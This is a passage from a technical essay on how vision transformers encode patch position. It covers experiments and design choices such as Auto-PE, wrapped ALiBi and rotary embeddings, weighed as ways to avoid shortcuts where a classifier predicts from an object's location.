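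These results show that the classifiers use position, but not that they ignore content. Swapping the features among all the patches scrambles the arrangement of the object's parts, and a network that recognises a coffee pot by its shape relies on where the spout is relative to the handle. In one example, the swap changed the prediction from coffee pot to water jug, which suggests the network was still using what the patches showed. Even the lowest accuracy in the table, 49%, is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes.

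The published swaps don't separate the effect of an object's location from the effect of how its parts are arranged. Shifting the position features of the whole object by the same distance would test location more specifically. A teapot's spout would keep its place relative to the handle, and only the pot's position in the image would change. If the model's answer changed, location itself would matter, not just arrangement.

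The position features also don't contain all the position information that a probe can read. After the researchers set these features to zero and added $\varepsilon$ back, a probe still identified a patch's exact position 57% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. If a network's answer stayed the same after such an edit, that would therefore be weak evidence that the network ignores position, because it might use the position information that the edit missed.

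Rotary models need a different edit, since the researchers found no comparable position features in them. Switching off only the row rotations or only the column rotations removes that coordinate. With the row rotations off in every block, probes for the row fell to about chance, while probes for the column stayed within seven points of their usual accuracy. When the researchers switched off all rotations in only the first six blocks, later blocks rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. If an early edit to a rotary model barely changes its answers, that may mean the position information has come back.

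### The same pixels with different position vectors

Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, kept the visual content fixed and changed its position. They took two overlapping crops of the same photograph, one shifted horizontally from the other by one, two or three steps. The overlap has the same pixels in both crops, but each piece of it is at a different position in each crop. They then compared the two output vectors for each piece using cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction.

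At three steps, the similarity was 0.74 for a standard vision transformer, 0.67 for CLIP and 0.53 for DINOv2. Shi and colleagues conclude that mismatched positions must cause the drop in similarity, because the pixels are identical. But each crop also contains a strip of the photograph that the other lacks, and attention mixes information from that strip into every patch, which could account for part of the drop.

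Their next experiment helps to separate the two causes. They gave matching pieces of the scene the same position in both crops, without any retraining:

| Model | Embedding | Similarity at three steps | With matching positions | Share of the gap to 1 that closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | Absolute | 0.74 | 0.93 | 74% |
| CLIP | Absolute | 0.67 | 0.87 | 59% |
| DINOv2 | Absolute | 0.53 | 0.58 | 11% |
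| DINOv3 | Rotary | 0.66 | 0.96 | 89% |
| SigLIP2 | Absolute | 0.69 | 0.62 | None |

Position explains most of the difference in the standard model and DINOv3, but little of it in DINOv2. In SigLIP2, matching the positions lowered the similarity at two and three steps, which contradicts the paper's statement that matching restored similarity in every model.

Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 370 pairs of stereo images, taken by two cameras side by side. They matched each patch in the left image to the patch in the right image with the most similar vector, and measured how far the match was from the correct point. They repeated this with the position information set to zero, shuffled the same way for both images, or shuffled differently for each. The table gives the average error in pixels for four of the models.

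| Model | Embedding | Intact | Set to zero | Same shuffle | Different shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Absolute | 11.4 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 63.9 |
| DeiT | Absolute | 14.7 | 26.2 | 10.4 | 66.9 |
| CLIP | Absolute | 21.4 | 53.8 | 19.2 | 66.8 |
| DINOv3 | Rotary | 11.7 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

For models with absolute embeddings, applying the same shuffle to both images reduced the error. Shi and colleagues infer that consistent positions matter more than correct ones.

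The choice of images suggests a simpler explanation. Most points in these stereo pairs move by less than the width of a patch, so a method that ignored the pixels and matched each patch to the same place in the other image would do well. Shuffling the position embeddings the same way in both images preserves this solution, because each place still has its own vector, shared by both images. The shuffle may even make the match more precise, since neighbouring places no longer have similar vectors. The low error with intact embeddings is therefore poor evidence that the models match what the patches show.

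In DINOv3, the same shuffle was as harmful as different ones, because shuffling rotary embeddings scrambles the offsets between patches in both images.

All of these edits put a trained network into a state that did not occur during training. Setting the position vectors to zero shows how much the trained network depends on them, but a network trained without them might learn to match patches by their content. Shi and colleagues give the same caveat about their results.

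### Testing whether position replaces content

A direct test for a positional shortcut would alter position and content separately in the same network. Suppose a network trained on circles on the left and squares on the right is shown a circle on the left. At a middle layer, the experimenter replaces the position information in the circle's patches with that of patches on the right, keeping the shape information unchanged. In a separate run, they replace the shape information with that of a square and keep the position information unchanged. If the network uses a positional shortcut, only the first edit should change its answer from "circle" to "square", whereas only the second should do so if the network detects shape regardless of position.

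In a model with absolute embeddings, swapping the position vectors of two groups of patches at the input gives the same tokens as swapping the patches in the image, so it adds nothing to an ordinary relocation test. Making the same edit deeper in the network can show at which layer the answer stops depending on location, or which heads pass the location on.

An unchanged answer after the second edit is convincing only if the edit replaced the shape. The experimenter can check this by making the same kind of edit in a second network, trained on shapes scattered over the image. If that network's answer changes from "circle" to "square", the method works, and the first network's unchanged answer is meaningful.

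The position edit needs a similar check, because a network may store an object's location outside the object's patches. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that answer questions about which coloured square is on which side of another. The researchers swapped internal vectors between regions that contained squares of the same colour, which changed the information about the squares' order but not their colours. They found this order information spread over strips of the image that included the background. An experimenter who edits only the circle's patches might therefore leave much of the information about its location intact, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use location.

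## Changing the positional embedding instead of the data

A designer who can't vary where objects appear in the images can instead try to limit the network's access to location by deleting, weakening or replacing the positional embedding. But the network also needs position to put the parts of an object together, so removing too much positional information lowers accuracy.

### Deleting the position vectors

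Position vectors have to be removed before training to avoid a large loss of accuracy. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, setting the position vectors of four trained ImageNet classifiers to zero lowered their accuracy from 79–85% to 24–40%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a network without position vectors from the start and lost only about three percentage points. Removing the vectors also seems to weaken shortcuts, since Suhail and colleagues' transformers without them depended less on a planted square.

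Bruintjes and van Gemert trained small vision transformers on five datasets, once with a default setup and once with a setup adapted to how much position matters in each dataset. Position matters little in EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, so its adapted network had no position vectors, averaged its patch tokens and trained on randomly rotated, scaled and sheared images. For the other datasets, the adapted network kept its position vectors, used a class token and trained without these distortions.

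| Dataset | Default setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 76.5% | 76.2% |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | 12.9% | 60.7% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9% | 94.8% |

The two columns differ in more than the embedding, and the distortions probably explain the gains on flowers and house numbers (SVHN). In a separate experiment without distortions, networks with ordinary learned vectors and average pooling scored 58.6% on flowers and 94.9% on house numbers, about the same as the adapted networks. A distortion that shifts a house number can put the wrong digit in the middle, so it makes sense that networks do better on SVHN without distortions.

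On EuroSAT, networks with learned position vectors scored about 90.7% in both experiments, so the rise to 92.4% probably comes from deleting the vectors. When Bruintjes and van Gemert changed only the embedding, removing it again improved accuracy on EuroSAT but greatly reduced it on SVHN. A network with rotary embeddings did better on EuroSAT than one with no embedding, scoring 93.4%.

### Scaling the position vectors with one number

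Instead of deciding in advance whether a dataset needs position, a designer can let training decide. Bruintjes and van Gemert's Auto-PE multiplies every position vector by the same trainable number $\gamma$:

$$Y_i = \mathrm{Linear}(X_i) + \gamma P_i$$

Training could also shrink the learned vectors without $\gamma$, but it would have to change every entry of every vector. With Auto-PE it has to change only the single number $\gamma$, which starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate 100 times that of the other weights. In the rotary version, each attention layer has its own $\gamma$, which multiplies the rotation angles, so $\gamma = 0$ means no rotation.

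| Dataset | Learned vectors | Learned, with Auto-PE | Rotary | Rotary, with Auto-PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 90.7% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 77.2% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| Flowers-102 | 58.6% | 59.2% | 58.8% | 57.7% |
| Imagenette | 75.7% | 76.5% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| SVHN | 94.9% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 97.6% |

On four of the five datasets, switching from learned to rotary embeddings helped more than adding Auto-PE to the learned ones. Bruintjes and van Gemert chose the starting value and learning rate of $\gamma$ using the test images of EuroSAT and Flowers-102, so the results on those two datasets may be too favourable.

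The gain on CIFAR-10 doesn't have that problem, but it depends on the training setup. In the default setup from the first table, adding Auto-PE to rotary embeddings lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 86.5%. On SVHN it lowered average accuracy from 93.4% to 86.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points over three runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. The gain for learned vectors on EuroSAT remained, with accuracy rising from 90.8% to 92.0%.

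Auto-PE is unlikely to prevent a positional shortcut. Training adjusts $\gamma$ to reduce errors on the training images, and if circles are always on the left, using location reduces those errors. On SVHN, where position helps, the rotary version learned larger angles than an ordinary rotary network.

A small $\gamma$ wouldn't prevent the shortcut either. In the four-patch example, the class token's output is nearly $P_1$ for a circle and $P_4$ for a square. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it is nearly $0.1\,P_1$ or $0.1\,P_4$, and a classifier with weights ten times as large separates these just as well. Only setting $\gamma = 0$, which is the same as deleting the vectors, removes the information.

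### Using distances instead of places

A relative scheme tells the network how patches lie in relation to each other, without giving each patch an address. One of the simplest is ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", which subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to the distance between two patches:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}} - m\,d(i,j)$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance and $m$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pawlowsky and colleagues used a version in which the distances wrap around, so the last column of the grid is next to the first, the bottom row is next to the top, and no patch is at an edge.

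This version makes the shortcut impossible for objects that move by whole patches on a plain background. Suppose a circle moves three patches to the right. Its patches keep the same queries, keys and distances from one another. Because the grid has no edges, each patch is surrounded by the same arrangement of black patches as before. Every layer therefore produces the same vectors, three patches further to the right, so their average doesn't change. A class token doesn't change either if it has the same distance to every patch.

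The network also can't learn a separate lookup for each position, because whatever it learns about a circle in one place applies in all the others. Random placement during training doesn't guarantee this. Unlike a network without position information, this one can distinguish a face from the same face cut up and rearranged, because rearranging the pieces changes the distances between them.

The drawback is that distance has no direction. Suppose a red block fills patch 3 of a row and a green block fills patch 6. Swapping them gives the same picture as reflecting the row about their midpoint, and a reflection changes none of the distances. The network must therefore give the same answer for "red left of green" and "green left of red".

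### Retraining DINOv2 with ALiBi

Pawlowsky and colleagues wanted to analyse microscope images of materials such as battery electrodes, which have no natural top or centre. DINOv2, an image model with learned position vectors, was poorly suited to this because some of the numbers it outputs for each patch rise steadily across the image, whatever the image shows.

To remove this pattern, they deleted the position vectors, added wrapped ALiBi and trained the network to reproduce the original model's outputs on ordinary photographs. They set the four outputs most tied to position to zero during training, but the other outputs still contained positional patterns. The new network could copy what the original had learned about content, but its design made the positional patterns hard to copy.

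They then trained a linear probe to predict each patch's coordinates and scored it with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average coordinate. On microscope images, the score fell from 0.86 to −0.06. The same treatment lowered the score for the rotary model DINOv3 from 0.97 to −0.31. When Pawlowsky and colleagues repeated the DINOv2 training with sinusoidal vectors in place of ALiBi, the positional patterns came back, so ALiBi itself must have removed them.

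The retrained DINOv2 still recognised content well. It scored 0.769 on a standard test of dividing photographs into objects, compared with 0.762 for the original. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ALiBi version of DINOv2 did much better than the original where a positional shortcut was likely. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a small classifier to label the regions in images of a nickel alloy, using the model's outputs and some simpler image measurements. With only 15 labelled scribbles over five images, the classifier scored 0.29 on new images with the original DINOv2 and 0.57 with the ALiBi version. With so few labels, chance links between location and class are likely, and a classifier with access to location information may learn them. More labels narrowed the gap, and the best scores were 0.69 for the original and 0.75 for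 the ALiBi version.

ALiBi has other drawbacks besides the loss of direction. The table of distances raised memory use for a 1,500 by 1,500 pixel image from 240 to 765 megabytes. On greatly enlarged images, the outputs for patches of the same object became less alike and depended more on local colour and texture. Letting each attention head learn its own $m$ brought back some of the positional patterns.

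Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) found in *When Attention Goes Blind* that ALiBi's penalties in language models can become so large that many attention weights round to zero. Pawlowsky and colleagues' version avoids this because they set $m$ to 1 and scaled the longest distance to 1. The penalty can then reduce a patch's weight relative to the others to no less than about 37% ($e^{-1}$).

### Which schemes can learn a location rule

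*How to encode location in the Vision Transformer?* (Zhang, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether different ways of encoding location can support a rule based on location alone. The experiments used a vision transformer with a single block and images containing a red and a green square. In one task, the label depended on which square was on the left. In another, it depended on whether both squares were in the upper or the lower half, so only location predicted it. A third task kept this rule but used different colours in the test images.

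| Scheme | Which square is on the left | Upper or lower half | Upper or lower half, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position information | 52.7% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Relative | 99.9% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Learned absolute | 99.4% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Fixed sinusoidal | 99.8% | 99.9% | 57.0% |
| Learnable Fourier | 99.6% | 100.0% | 98.5% |

The relative scheme in the table has a trainable vector for every offset between two patches, so it encodes the direction from one patch to the other. The learnable Fourier scheme computes each position vector from the patch's coordinates, using trainable sine and cosine functions and a small network.

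With the relative scheme, this one-block network learned the order of the squares but could hardly learn the location rule, which is what someone trying to prevent a positional shortcut would want.

The sinusoidal network learned the location rule for the colours it had seen but usually failed to apply it to new ones. Its accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, so a few runs probably transferred the rule. Zhang suggests that the network mixes location with appearance because its position vectors can't change. Such mixing wouldn't prevent a shortcut, since the network still scored 99.9% on images like those in training.

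Learned vectors, by contrast, adapted to the rule. After training, patches in the same half of the image had similar vectors, and the vectors changed sharply at the boundary between the halves. This supports the earlier suspicion that a network can represent "left half" as a single feature.

### How rotary networks find the edge

Zhang's result for the relative scheme doesn't carry over to deeper networks with rotary embeddings, although these also encode only offsets. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* trained probes to read a patch's row and column from four such networks. At the input to the fifth block, the probes were 95% to 100% accurate for patches at the image border and 14% to 56% accurate for central patches, compared with 7% for guessing.

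Once a border patch's vector encodes that the patch has no neighbours on one side, the next layer can encode in the adjacent patch's vector that it is one step from the edge, and so on. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the edge, which is consistent with the information spreading inwards this way.

The class token could also provide absolute location, because the networks don't rotate it, so it acts like a token at a fixed place. To test this, the researchers stopped all patches from attending to the class token and similar extra tokens. Probes for border patches were still 72% to 91% accurate, so the border must supply much of the information.

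In that test, the class token could still attend to the patches, which is how the earlier rotary example distinguished left from right. Wrapping the image around would therefore not be enough to prevent a shortcut in a rotary network with a class token. A network that separates circles on the left from squares on the right also doesn't need the exact column, so even the rough information in the centre may be enough.

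The positional embedding scheme alone doesn't determine how much location information reaches the output. Pawlowsky and colleagues could predict coordinates well from DINOv3 but hardly at all from EVA02 ($R^2$ of 0.09), though both use rotary embeddings. Most models trained with labels or captions scored low, while those trained on images alone scored high. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the network may have used location earlier and then discarded it.

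### When a network needs more position information

Some tasks call for the opposite change. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that require transforming small coloured grids according to a hidden rule. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on each of 400 puzzles, with a million generated examples per puzzle. A plain vision transformer solved 18% of the test examples, where an answer counted as correct only if every pixel was right.

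This network did have position vectors, but they were poorly suited to grids of different sizes. Each pixel was a token, and the network numbered the pixels in reading order, so the same position vector could stand for different places in grids of different widths. For example, the eighth pixel is in the second row and third column of a grid five pixels wide, but in the fourth column of that row when the grid is four pixels wide.

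Li and colleagues padded all grids to the same size, marked their borders with special tokens and gave each pixel a sinusoidal vector for its row and column. The share of solved examples rose to 66%. It reached 75% when they added trainable weights for content and position, a number identifying each pixel's object, and a version of ALiBi with different slopes for earlier and later pixels. The different slopes provide some of the directional information that distances alone lack.

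Li and colleagues also tried scaling the position vectors by a single trainable number, as Auto-PE does. On ten puzzles, this network solved 0.8% of the examples, against 71.8% without the scaling. This large a drop is odd, because scaling each entry of the vectors separately gave 70.9%. The single number may only have slowed learning. In a set of ten puzzles, their final model solved 0.5% of the examples after training on 500,000 examples per puzzle and 73% after a million, so a small delay could look like complete failure.

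### Choosing between the data and the model

For someone who makes their own images, changing the data is usually better than changing the embedding. Scattering the objects takes little work, removes the link between location and label for any architecture, and leaves the network free to use position where the task requires it. An embedding can't separate proper from improper uses of location. For example, one that lets a network find the middle digit of a house number also lets it learn that a certain digit usually appears in a certain place.

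Changing the model makes more sense when the dataset is already fixed and neither absolute location nor direction matters, as with many satellite and microscope images. It is especially useful when labels are few, because accidental links between location and class are then hard to avoid. For objects on a plain background, wrapped ALiBi also guarantees the same output when an object moves by any whole number of patches. Without it, the model would need training images covering every location.

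Neither change removes cues in the pixels, such as a difference in area between the shapes or a background that gets brighter from left to right.

Researchers can also use a network with wrapped ALiBi to check someone else's dataset. If it scores 100% on images with circles on the left and squares on the right, the pixels must contain enough information to tell the classes apart without position vectors. An ordinary vision transformer trained on the same images might still classify them by location.
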